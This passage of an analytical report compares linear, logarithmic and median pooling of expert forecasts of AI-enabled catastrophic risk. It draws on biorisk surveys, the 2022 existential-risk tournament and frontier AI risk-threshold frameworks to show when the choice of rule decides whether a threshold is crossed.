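The right factor depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps. If n experts share a base rate and their evidence is independent given the outcome, the right factor is n, because their likelihood ratios multiply. If they have all read the same reports and interpreted them correctly, the right factor is 1. For a panel on AI-assisted attacks, it could lie anywhere in between, and analysts usually choose the value that would have made forecasts on past questions most accurate.

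*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the concern that extremizing adds a free parameter. Some factor will improve almost any set of forecasts in hindsight, but it may not help with the next set. On the 847 Metaculus questions with recency weights, a factor of 2.5 improved the logarithmic pool's Brier loss from 0.116 to 0.115 but worsened its log loss, which punishes confident mistakes much more heavily, from 0.370 to 0.386. The Metaculus community was underconfident in its early years and later became better calibrated, so the analyst who ran the comparison advised against extremizing its future forecasts.

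For the AI panel, a factor of one is the sensible default unless the organiser has both a defensible base rate and some idea of how much the experts' evidence overlaps.

### How few of the forecasts were below 1%

None of the linear, logarithmic or median pools in the Metaculus comparison was below 1%, because the site recorded forecasts on a scale from 1% to 99% and these pools can't fall below the lowest forecast. On that scale, everyone on the AI panel except D and E would have had to answer 1%.

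*Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) reports that, for a set of 166 events, Good Judgment forecasters gave their probabilities to two decimal places. They could answer 0% or 1% but nothing in between, so a pool could fall below 1% only if some forecasters had answered zero. The analysis of superforecasters replaced each zero with 0.1%, so any logarithmic pool below 1% depended partly on that choice.

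The forecasters also had little reason to distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance, because they knew the tournament would use the Brier score. Reporting 1% when they believed 0.1% would worsen their expected score by only about 0.00008.

### How many questions a test would need

Suppose a set of questions has a true rate of 0.4%. One pooling rule gives every question 0.4%, and another gives 0.1%, which is close to the disagreement between the linear and logarithmic pools on the AI panel. The expected difference in log loss per question is

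0.004 × ln(0.004/0.001) + 0.996 × ln(0.996/0.999) = 0.00255

Evidence of 20 to 1 in favour of the better forecast equals ln 20, or about 3.00 nats (the nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit). At 0.00255 nats per question, a test needs about 1,200 independent questions, all about events this rare. The whole Metaculus sample is smaller than that.

Even then the result would depend on about five events. There is about a 15% chance that two or fewer would happen, in which case the evidence would favour the wrong forecast. Brier scores would not reveal the difference between the forecasts, because it is expected to be only (0.004 − 0.001)², or 0.000009, and the published scores are rounded to three or four decimals.

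The required number grows quickly as the rules' results get closer together. One analyst averaged four estimates of the annual probability of nuclear war: 1.40%, 2.21%, 0.39% and 0.40%. Their linear pool is 1.10% and their logarithmic pool is 0.84%. If the linear pool were right, it would take nearly 8,000 independent years for the evidence to favour it by the same 20 to 1.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. A thousand questions about whether various AI models will contribute to an attack this year would carry much less information, because a single change in the world could affect most of the answers.

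### Error rates in nuclear plants and other small probabilities

Analysts can test experts' estimates of small probabilities against measured error rates, without waiting for thousands of separate questions to resolve. If operators perform a task 10,000 times and make ten errors, the error rate is 0.1%, give or take about a third of that. Each task then provides far more information than one yes-or-no outcome.

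Nuclear safety analysts have long needed estimates of the probability of human error to combine with the probabilities of equipment failures. In 1983 Seaver and Stillwell recommended the geometric mean for pooling experts' estimates of human error in nuclear power plants. The geometric mean works well when experts are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, but the recommendation doesn't by itself show that this is true of them.

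For *A Meta-Data Informed Comparison of Expert Judgment Reliability*, Mosleh and Feldman (2016) collected 529 expert estimates of 67 probabilities and frequencies whose true values were known, such as the chance that an attack on a computer system succeeds. They did not compare pooling rules, but the errors were close to symmetric, as the logarithmic pool requires. About 11% of the estimates were at least ten times too high, and 8% were at least ten times too low.

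The very large errors are a problem for the logarithmic pool, however. Roughly half the estimates were within a factor of two of the truth, yet one in ten was wrong by a factor of 40 or more. If the logarithms of the errors followed a bell curve with the same middle half, one in ten would be wrong by a factor of about 5 or more. When errors are independent and very large ones are this common, the median can be more accurate than the logarithmic pool, because a few extreme answers shift an average of logarithms but have little effect on the median. Some of the very large errors may instead appear because the data mix easy questions with hard ones, and that mixing would not favour the median on any particular panel.

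Estimates of the smallest probabilities were the least reliable. In Mosleh and Feldman's fitted model, an estimate had nearly a 60% chance of being off by a factor of ten or more when the true value was about 1 in 100,000. Errors of at least a factor of two were at least twice as likely to be overestimates as underestimates. If experts on rare catastrophes err in the same way, all three rules will tend to give figures that are too high, and the linear pool will give the highest figure when the experts' answers are widely spread.

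That inference needs care because Mosleh and Feldman sorted the questions by their true values. Reasonable estimates are most likely to be too high on questions with exceptionally low true values. But an organiser who receives an answer of 0.01% knows only the estimate, and exceptionally low estimates could tend to be too low. Testing this would require sorting the same data by the experts' answers and checking how often events given 0.01% or 0.1% happened.

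## How far apart do the rules come on real surveys of AI risk?

In the best public data on how forecasters disagree about human extinction from AI, the linear pool is 22 times the logarithmic pool and nine times the median. Surveys about biological attacks and accidents are more relevant to the decisions that AI developers face, but their published results are mostly medians and quartiles. The quartiles from the one survey that published them are enough to show that the linear pool is above the median and the logarithmic pool is almost certainly below it.

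### Forecasts around a laboratory trial

In mid-2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. It gave 153 people eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models, some of them with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In the first group 6.6% of people completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the second, and the difference was not statistically significant.

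The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, and Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. One question asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%. A quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005% or less and another quarter 1% or more, so the quartiles differ by a factor of 200.

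These three numbers set a floor under the linear pool. Give everyone the lowest answer that the quartiles allow, which is zero for the bottom quarter, 0.005% for the next, 0.3% for the third and 1% for the top. Then

linear pool ≥ ¼ × (0% + 0.005% + 0.3% + 1%) = 0.33%

The linear pool is therefore above the median even on the most sceptical reading of the data. The quartiles don't give a useful upper limit for the pool, because the top quarter of respondents could have answered anything from 1% upwards. If their answers averaged 5%, the linear pool would be between 1.3% and 1.6%.

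The logarithmic pool depends on distances in log odds, and here the lower quartile is much further from the median than the upper quartile is. The lower quartile is 60 times below the median, or 1.78 units on the base-10 scale, while the upper quartile is only 3.3 times above it, or 0.53 units. Answers in the top quarter would have to be extraordinarily high to make up for this. If everyone in the bottom quarter said exactly 0.005%, the highest answer possible in that quarter, and the two middle quarters were spread evenly in log odds, the top quarter would need a logarithmic pool of 43% for a single year to bring the pool of all 77 forecasters up to the median of 0.3%.

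A rough estimate of the gap requires an assumption about the answers beyond the quartiles. If each half of the answers follows its own bell curve on the log scale, the linear pool is about 1.4% and the logarithmic pool about 0.05%. The linear figure depends on the highest answers and the logarithmic figure on the lowest, and three quartiles are weak evidence about either.

### How the forecasts moved after the trial

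The trial's results surprised most of the forecasters. The median forecaster had expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with language models to finish the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. On the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. This group's initial forecasts also varied widely, with quartiles of 0.01% and 0.725%, so their linear pool was above 0.2% and again higher than their initial median.

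A change in the median is weak evidence of how the other pools moved. A forecaster who went from 5% to 1% would have lowered the linear pool of the 65 forecasts by 0.06 percentage points without affecting the median, since both answers are above it. Parry and colleagues report that the range between the quartiles became much narrower, which would tend to bring the three rules closer together. But the forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the trial's results, so some may have learned from the evidence while others simply moved towards the group. Agreement that comes from moving towards the group makes the choice of rule matter less without making any of the pooled estimates more accurate.

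The survey also asked forecasters how their estimates would change if a later trial found a larger effect. If 25% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of the group without them, the median risk estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% of the group with language models succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. Pooling such increases is a separate problem, because the ratio of two medians may not equal the median of the forecasters' own ratios.

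### Two studies of AI-assisted biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a larger set of conditional forecasts, from a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The Institute and its partner SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so, although most participants had not expected it until after 2030.

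In another scenario, AI let half of all non-experts synthesise influenza, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate dropped to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

The median gives a weak lower bound on the linear pool. At least half of the experts answered 0.3% or more, so the average across all experts must be at least 0.15%. In the scenario with a median of 1.5%, it must be at least 0.75%. The median gives no corresponding bound on the logarithmic pool. The summary's chart shows a 95% interval around each median. These intervals describe how precisely the survey estimated the median, so they would shrink as more experts took part, even if the experts disagreed as much as before.

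Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, studied a narrower danger, an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. He built a model with six parameters, including the number of people able to make a virus and the share of them who would try, and estimated an annual risk of 0.15%. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, with a median of 0.1%. Assuming that AI could coach science graduates through the laboratory work and the planning of an attack, the estimates rose to about 1% for Righetti and 0.6% for the reviewers.

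The reviewers also gave a 5th and a 95th percentile for each quantity, and Righetti took the median of each. This method can leave out most of the disagreement. On some parameters, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's. Suppose three reviewers give ranges of 0.001% to 0.01%, 0.03% to 0.3%, and 1% to 10%. The medians of the endpoints are 0.03% and 0.3%, which is the middle reviewer's range. Someone who thought each reviewer equally likely to be right would pool their distributions linearly and put only a 30% chance on the truth lying in that range. The published range for the reviewers' baseline, 0.01% to 1%, could be too narrow for the same reason.

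The choice between a mean and a median also arises within one person's estimate. Righetti's 0.15% is the median of a distribution with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. If that distribution is roughly lognormal, its mean is about 0.35%. The mean is the probability Righetti should use to bet on whether such an epidemic happens this year, because it weights each possible risk level by how likely he thinks it is. An organiser who collects "best guesses" may therefore receive medians from some experts and means from others, and these can differ by a factor of two before pooling.

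### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its organisers asked superforecasters and specialists for the probability of various catastrophes and paid them for accuracy and persuasive arguments. The forecasts are very useful for comparing pooling rules because the organisers published the individual answers. They are a poor guide to what the same people would say now, because forecasting closed shortly before ChatGPT was released.

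An independent analyst converted each forecaster's probability p of extinction by 2100 into a constant annual risk of 1 − (1 − p)^(1/78), counting 78 years from 2023. The analyst then pooled these annual risks in several ways. The figures below leave out answers of exactly zero.

| Annual risk of extinction | Linear | Median | Logarithmic | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 0.165% | 0.0287% | 0.0136% | 12 |
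| AI | 0.120% | 0.0129% | 0.00548% | 22 |
| Nuclear war | 0.0208% | 0.00128% | 0.000937% | 22 |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.0084% | 0.000064% | 0.000047% | 179 |

The three rules' results fall in the same order in every row, which the shape of the AI answers explains. These answers are lopsided in the same way as the outbreak forecasts, but more strongly. The 95th percentile is 46 times the median, while the 5th percentile is about 1/11,000 of it. The long tail of tiny answers pulls the logarithmic pool below the median.

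One forecaster's annual figure of 3.19% accounts for 17% of the linear pool for AI, and the eight highest answers together account for at least 39%. The lowest nonzero answer was about 1 in 8 trillion, and replacing it with 1 in a million would raise the logarithmic pool of all 156 nonzero answers by 11%. Neither rule gives the 156 people equal influence in any ordinary sense, so anyone who reports either pool ought to check who the few influential forecasters were and how they reasoned.

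The lognormal approximation for large panels is inaccurate here. The distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles implies a standard deviation of 1.7 orders of magnitude, which under the approximation would make the linear pool more than two thousand times the median. The actual ratio is nine, much smaller because no forecast can exceed 100%.

Natural extinction is the only row with independent evidence about which rule does better. The linear pool's annual risk of 0.0084% implies an average wait of about 12,000 years, but *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 300,000. The logarithmic pool and the median imply waits of two million and 1.6 million years, which fit that record easily. Someone who first treated every forecaster as equally likely to be right, and then accounted for humanity's long survival, would give almost no weight to the highest answers. The equal-weight linear pool is therefore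 hard to defend for natural risks. The same check isn't possible for AI, because humanity has no long history of exposure to the risk the forecasters had in mind.

### Differences between groups and within them

Pooling the published medians of different groups hides most of the difference between the rules. In the tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The linear pool of these medians is 1.7% and the logarithmic pool is 1.1%, a difference of only a factor of 1.6. But most of the disagreement was within the groups. The highest answer from a superforecaster was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

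The gap between the groups was larger for nearer dates. By 2030, the medians were 0.0001% for superforecasters and 0.02% for AI experts, a factor of 200, compared with a factor of eight for 2100. The AI experts also disagreed more among themselves about 2030 than about 2100, with answers spanning about ten orders of magnitude. This is a problem for anyone making decisions about a model this year, because the rules will usually differ most over the short periods those decisions concern.

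A median for the whole tournament also depends on how many people the organisers recruited from each group. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) shows how far apart the groups were on another question, the chance that by 2100 a genetically engineered pandemic would kill more than 1% of the population within five years. The median biorisk expert said 10.25%, which was about the 90th percentile among superforecasters. About a tenth of the superforecasters gave answers that round to 0.0%. The top tenth of answers alone put the superforecasters' linear pool at about 1% or more. Adding more biorisk experts to such a panel would raise the result under all three rules, and a large enough change in membership could affect it more than switching rules.

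Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best reasons, did not materially move either group. They write that this would be puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views and had little fear of being proved wrong about the distant future. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

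The persistence of the disagreement counts against treating it as random error, which is the assumption that best supports the logarithmic pool. Independent errors should shrink when people spend months comparing their reasoning. Stable disagreement looks more like a mixture of a few rival views of AI. But that doesn't justify weighting the 156 forecasters equally, because how many held each view depended on recruitment.

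Weighting the experts by their accuracy on shorter-term questions would do little to settle whether the high or the low answers deserve more trust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes. The experts' accuracy on those questions had no meaningful relationship with their long-term forecasts of risk.

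### What to do with zeros

Seven of the 163 answers on AI extinction were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters. Leaving out the zeros stops them from forcing the logarithmic pool to zero, but it also removes the most sceptical answers.

Suppose the analyst had instead replaced each zero with a small number f. If G is the geometric mean of the 156 other answers, then for probabilities this small

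logarithmic pool ≈ G^(156/163) × f^(7/163)

The exponent on f is only 0.043, but f can vary over many orders of magnitude.

| Treatment of the seven zeros | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.120% | 0.0055% |
| Replace with 1 in a million | 0.115% | 0.0046% |
| Replace with 1 in a trillion | 0.115% | 0.0025% |
| Replace with 1 in a quadrillion | 0.115% | 0.0019% |

Replacing the zeros with one in a trillion instead of one in a million cuts the logarithmic pool by 45%. Keeping the zeros lowers the median slightly, because the middle answer moves down three or four places in the ranking, but the choice of replacement value doesn't affect the median.

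Replacing zeros with a floor of one in a million, perhaps the more natural choice, would rank them above more than 5% of the nonzero answers. Someone who said that extinction was impossible would then count as more worried than a forecaster who said 1 in 100 million. The analyst could fix this by raising every answer below the floor to the floor, which would also limit the influence of the smallest nonzero answers. Alternatively, the analyst could set the floor below the smallest nonzero answer, but each zero would then have more influence than any other answer.

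It is better to deal with zeros during the survey, when respondents can say whether they meant "impossible", "too small to bother with" or "the form would not take enough decimal places". For a pool that has already been published, an analyst should at least state the floor and show the result with a different one.

### Why report a median?

The Institute's headline figures in all three surveys are medians, and there are good practical reasons to use medians for data of this kind. Taking a median doesn't require deciding what small probability a reported zero stands for, and careless answers tend to have little effect on the result. The tournament seems to have had some careless answers. Participants later described people who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and one who put the number of humans still to be born at less than 100.

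The median ignores how far away the other answers are, so an analyst who thinks the worried minority might be right cannot take the probability of extinction from it. Most readers would find the median more useful alongside the quartiles, the linear and logarithmic pools, and the number of zero answers, all of which fit on one line of a table.

### Percentages or odds

The wording of a question can affect the result far more than the pooling rule. The organisers of the tournament also surveyed members of the public about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, and 1 in 30 million when it asked for odds and included examples of very unlikely events. These medians differ by a factor of 1.5 million, compared with a factor of 22 between the linear and logarithmic pools on AI.

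The format and the examples both changed in this test, so it doesn't show which had the effect. The participants were also members of the public, and professional forecasters may be harder to sway, though they are unlikely to be immune. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. One critic suspects that the experts' median of 3% reflects that list. Another reader replied that the earlier and new estimates may be close because similar people produced both.

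Righetti gave his reviewers a scale of familiar probabilities to compare their answers with. It ran from 1 in 20, for a pandemic the size of swine flu in a given year, to 1 in a million, for being struck by lightning. A scale like this helps people tell 0.1% from 0.001%, since both percentages look close to zero. But it may also influence which answers seem reasonable, and a scale that stopped at 1 in 1,000 might well produce higher forecasts.

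A change of format affects the three rules differently. Suppose that on the five-expert AI panel a switch to odds led the three sceptics to divide their answers by 1,000, while D and E stayed at 1%. The linear pool would fall from 0.416% to 0.400%, the logarithmic pool from 0.100% to 0.0016%, and the median from 0.05% to 0.00005%. If the new format raised the answers of D and E instead, the linear pool would move the most. An organiser can measure the effect by asking each half of a panel the question in a different format. This takes little extra work and shows whether the low answers are stable enough to justify the weight that the logarithmic pool gives them.

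## Can the pooling rule alone carry a risk across an action threshold?

The pooling rule alone can carry a risk across an action threshold whenever the threshold lies between the figures that different rules produce. An action threshold is a probability, fixed in advance, above which a developer or regulator must act, for example by adding safeguards or withholding a model. Suppose a developer sets one at 0.3% a year and consults the five-expert AI panel. The linear pool (0.416%) exceeds the threshold, but the logarithmic pool (0.100%) and the median (0.05%) fall below it.

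No AI developer or regulator is known to have made a decision that depended on the pooling rule, mainly because their thresholds describe what a model can do rather than how probable a catastrophe is. But researchers have proposed probability thresholds, and different pooling rules can put the same real forecasts on opposite sides of one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey about outbreaks in 2028, for example, a threshold of 0.32% would fall between the median and the linear pool.

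### What each rule requires

For n equally weighted experts and a threshold T, the pooled risk is above the threshold under these conditions:

linear: p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ > nT

logarithmic: average of the experts' log odds > log[T/(1−T)]

median (odd n): more than half of the experts answer above T

With five experts, the linear pool exceeds a threshold of 0.3% when their answers add up to more than 1.5%. D and E's answers alone add up to 2%. A single answer just over 1.5% would be enough, even if the other four experts said zero.

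The logarithmic pool crosses the threshold only if the average log odds exceed −2.52, and the panel's average is −3.00. To raise the average that far, either every expert would have to triple their odds or E alone would have to move from 1% to 71%. The median crosses only if a third expert's probability is above the threshold, so C would have to move from 0.05% to more than 0.3%.

The table shows how small changes to the panel affect the verdicts.

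| Panel | Linear | Logarithmic | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 0.416% (above) | 0.100% | 0.05% |
| A sixth expert at 10% | 2.0% (above) | 0.22% | 0.525% (above) or 0.22% |
| A answers 1 in 100 million | 0.414% (above) | 0.016% | 0.05% |
| E declines to take part | 0.27% | 0.056% | 0.035% or 0.032% |
| Two more experts at 0.001% | 0.297% | 0.027% | 0.02% |

With a sixth expert at 10%, the two middle answers are 0.05% and 1%. Their arithmetic midpoint is 0.525% and their geometric midpoint is 0.22%, so whether the median crosses the action threshold depends on which midpoint the analyst takes. An analyst who picked the median to avoid choosing between arithmetic and geometric averages still has to choose between them. Inviting an odd number of experts doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025),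 a study of AI-assisted malware, eleven experts agreed to take part but only seven answered every question, so the number of answers could differ between questions.

The sixth expert quintuples the linear pool, but would have to answer 42% to push the logarithmic pool across the action threshold. Sceptics have more effect on the logarithmic pool. When A's answer falls from 0.01% to 1 in 100 million, that pool drops to about a sixth of its value, and D would have to go from 1% to 99% to cancel the change. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the effect of a zero answer a veto, and counts its absence as a disadvantage of the linear pool. That makes sense if the members of a group are vetoing outcomes they detest, but on a risk panel the veto lets an expert who thinks the danger impossible block the safeguards.

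The last two rows show that the linear pool's result is fragile too. If one expert is absent, or two more sceptics join, the pooled probability falls below 0.3% even though nobody has changed their estimate.

### How should uplift be pooled?

A threshold can also apply to uplift, the increase in the probability of a catastrophe from access to an AI model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a limit on how many percentage points a system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They advise against stating uplift as a relative increase, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

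Write bᵢ for expert i's probability without the model and aᵢ for the probability with it. The linear pool respects differences:

Σ wᵢaᵢ − Σ wᵢbᵢ = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

The linear pool rises by the average of the experts' increases in probability. The logarithmic pool's odds rise by a factor equal to the geometric mean of the factors by which the experts' odds rise. The median follows neither rule, because a different expert may hold the middle estimate after the increase.

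| | Without the model | With the model | Increase in points | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.01% | 1% | 0.99 | 100 |
| Second expert | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0 | 1 |
| Third expert | 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Linear pool | 0.437% | 0.933% | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.145% | 0.768% | 0.62 | 5.3 |
| Median pool | 0.3% | 1% | 0.7 | 3.3 |

The median risk rises by 0.7 points, but the median of the three experts' own increases is 0.5 points. The gap is larger in relative terms. Going by the medians, the model more than triples the risk, but the median expert thinks it raises the risk by half.

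In this example the linear pool is no longer the most cautious rule. If the threshold were an increase of 0.6 points, the logarithmic pool and the difference between the medians would be above it, and the linear pool would be below. The logarithmic pool rises this much because the first expert's estimate increases a hundredfold, to 1%, from a very low figure that had held the pool down. A developer who wanted to stay under an uplift threshold would prefer the linear pool here, but would usually prefer one of the other two for a threshold on total risk.

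A natural choice is to match the pooling rule to the threshold's unit. If the threshold is in percentage points, linear pooling suits it, because averaging the experts' increases gives the same answer as subtracting one linear pool from the other. An organiser who prefers medians would do better to ask each expert how much the model adds, since the median of those answers at least describes a typical expert's view of the uplift.

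The experts also need a common baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. If one expert assumes a world without AI and another assumes last year's models, no pooling rule can make their estimates comparable. A moving baseline also lets risk build up unnoticed. If each of ten successive models adds 0.2 points of risk, none exceeds a limit of 0.3 points above the previous model, but the total risk rises by 2 points.

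In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one expert's estimate with AI assistance was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline on the form. Suppose four experts think that AI doubles the number of attackers, and a fifth expert makes this mistake and gives a multiple of one third. The geometric mean of their multiples falls from 2 to 1.4, while the median stays at 2.

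### Does expected harm require the linear pool?

A common argument for the linear pool starts from expected harm, the probability of a catastrophe times its size. If the catastrophe would cost H, expert i expects a loss of pᵢH. Averaging the experts' expected losses gives

Σ wᵢ(pᵢH) = (Σ wᵢpᵢ) × H

The right-hand side is the linear pool times H, so anyone who cares about expected harm should apparently use the linear pool.

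The algebra is correct, but the left-hand side is the decision-maker's expected loss only if wᵢ is the chance that expert i has the right model. In that case the answers form a mixture and the linear pool follows. Otherwise the expected loss is P × H, where P is the probability the decision-maker holds after hearing the experts. The pooling rule was supposed to supply P, so the argument then assumes what is in dispute. If the experts are all reading the same evidence with random errors, the best estimate for the AI panel is the logarithmic pool with its correction for small panels, about 0.15%. Expected harm is then about 0.15% of H, which is below the threshold.

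A decision-maker may not know which account of the disagreement is right. If q is the chance that it is a mixture and the only alternative is random error, the probability is

q × 0.416% + (1 − q) × 0.15%

This exceeds 0.3% when q is above about 56%. At even odds it is 0.28%, just under the threshold. The calculation is a mixture of explanations rather than experts, so supporters of the linear pool are right about one thing. A serious possibility that the high answers are correct counts in proportion to its probability, however low the other experts' estimates are.

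When experts also disagree about the size of the catastrophe, the expected loss under a mixture of their views is the average of their expected losses. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, and another gives a 0.01% chance of one that kills 1,000. Their expected deaths are 1,000 and 0.1, which average about 500. Multiplying the average probability by the average death toll instead gives 255, about half as many.

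Righetti's study of epidemics started by lone attackers shows how much the choice of summary can matter. He estimated that AI coaching in laboratory work and attack planning would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he valued at about $100 billion and judged enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. His reviewers' medians rose from 2,000 deaths to 8,000. At the same value per death, that increase is worth about $50 billion, half of what he took the definition to require. But all of these figures are medians, and expected harm depends on means. If Righetti's own distributions are roughly lognormal, their means differ by about 50,000 deaths, or about $400 billion.

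### False alarms, misses and late choices

The action threshold can already reflect that failing to prevent a catastrophe is usually much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards, which is another common reason given for preferring the linear pool. If safeguards cost C and would prevent a loss of L, they are worth their cost when the probability is above C/L. With safeguards at $30 million a year and a loss of $10 billion, the threshold is 0.3%. If the loss were $40 billion, the threshold would be 0.075%, and the logarithmic pool would cross it as well.

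A developer who lowers the threshold because misses are costly, and then picks the linear pool for the same reason, has counted that concern twice. With the $10 billion loss, if the true risk is 0.416%, going without safeguards costs an average of $11.6 million a year more than having them. If the true risk is 0.1%, adding them wastes an average of $20 million a year. The false alarm is the more expensive mistake here, even though a catastrophe costs more than 300 times as much as the safeguards, because the threshold already accounts for the size of the loss. Koessler and colleagues likewise put the allowance for uncertainty in the threshold, recommending a margin of safety that grows with how consequential and irreversible the harm would be.

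Choosing the pooling rule after seeing the experts' answers creates an incentive problem. A developer close to a launch could choose the median because it falls below the threshold, while a critic of the launch could choose the linear pool because it falls above, and both could defend their choice with published arguments. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and that fixing thresholds beforehand shifts the pressure onto the estimates. Choosing the pooling rule late is an easy way to give in to that pressure because it can change the estimate without anyone influencing an expert or altering an answer.

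Their suggested protections include outside assessors, and splitting a risk into stages so that no assessor can see what their answer implies. For a biological attack, separate people might estimate the chances of ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. This makes it harder for assessors to aim for a particular total, but it gives the person who pools the answers more room to influence that total. Suppose two experts at each of the five stages answer 10% and 50%. The linear pool is 30% at each stage and the logarithmic pool is 25%. Multiplied over five stages, these give 0.243% and 0.098%, which fall on opposite sides of a 0.2% threshold.

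### Which AI thresholds are probabilities?

Other industries have long stated thresholds as probabilities. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require operators to reduce the risk until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

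Strict limits can make the pooling rule irrelevant. All three pools of the AI panel are above the nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000, so the model would exceed it under any of them. But for the 2022 tournament's forecasts of human extinction from AI, the pooling rule would decide whether the risk exceeded that limit, because the median is 0.013% a year and the logarithmic pool is 0.0055%. Nobody applies the nuclear limit to AI, and regulators disagree widely about such limits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable annual probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. That 100,000-fold range is far larger than the difference the pooling rule made in any of the surveys, so choosing which industry's threshold to borrow matters more than choosing between means and medians.

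The effect of the pooling rule can also depend on whether a limit applies to each hazard separately or to their total. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast from a rocket launch, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A change like this makes little difference under the linear pool, but under the other rules it can change whether a risk passes. For the security analyst and the biosafety officer, pooling the odds for each route gave 0.100%, which would pass a limit of 0.15% per route, but their agreed total of 1.01% is more than three times a combined limit of 0.3%.

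Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies define risk thresholds, use them to help decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards, and rely mainly on those capability thresholds in practice. They argue that until estimates of AI risk become more reliable, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Later work has tried to make the estimates usable. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break attacks into steps and ask experts how much AI would help with each. They then run simulations to estimate, for example, the probability that annual damage exceeds a given dollar amount.

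Their simulations sample across both the experts and the steps, and the sampling method can determine which kind of pool results. If each run picks one expert at random and uses that expert's figures for every step, the average of the runs is a linear pool of the experts' complete estimates. If each step picks an expert afresh, a run can combine one expert's optimistic estimate for one step with another's pessimistic estimate for the next, and the average is a product of linear pools, one for each step. A threshold that looks purely numerical can therefore depend on how the sampling is coded.

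Developers' own policies mostly avoid the issue. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical one as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers, because it gave no probability for any specific risk. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May for Californian and EU rules, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. By August it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

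*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that developers' cyber thresholds generally lack explicit probabilities and rely on words such as "meaningful" and "significant". A few include other kinds of numbers. Magic refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, Meta to vulnerabilities that would take human teams at least a month to find, and xAI to events with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity as a sign of high risk, but OpenAI later dropped this criterion. Ziosi and colleagues also report that AI companies mostly use capabilities as a proxy for risk.

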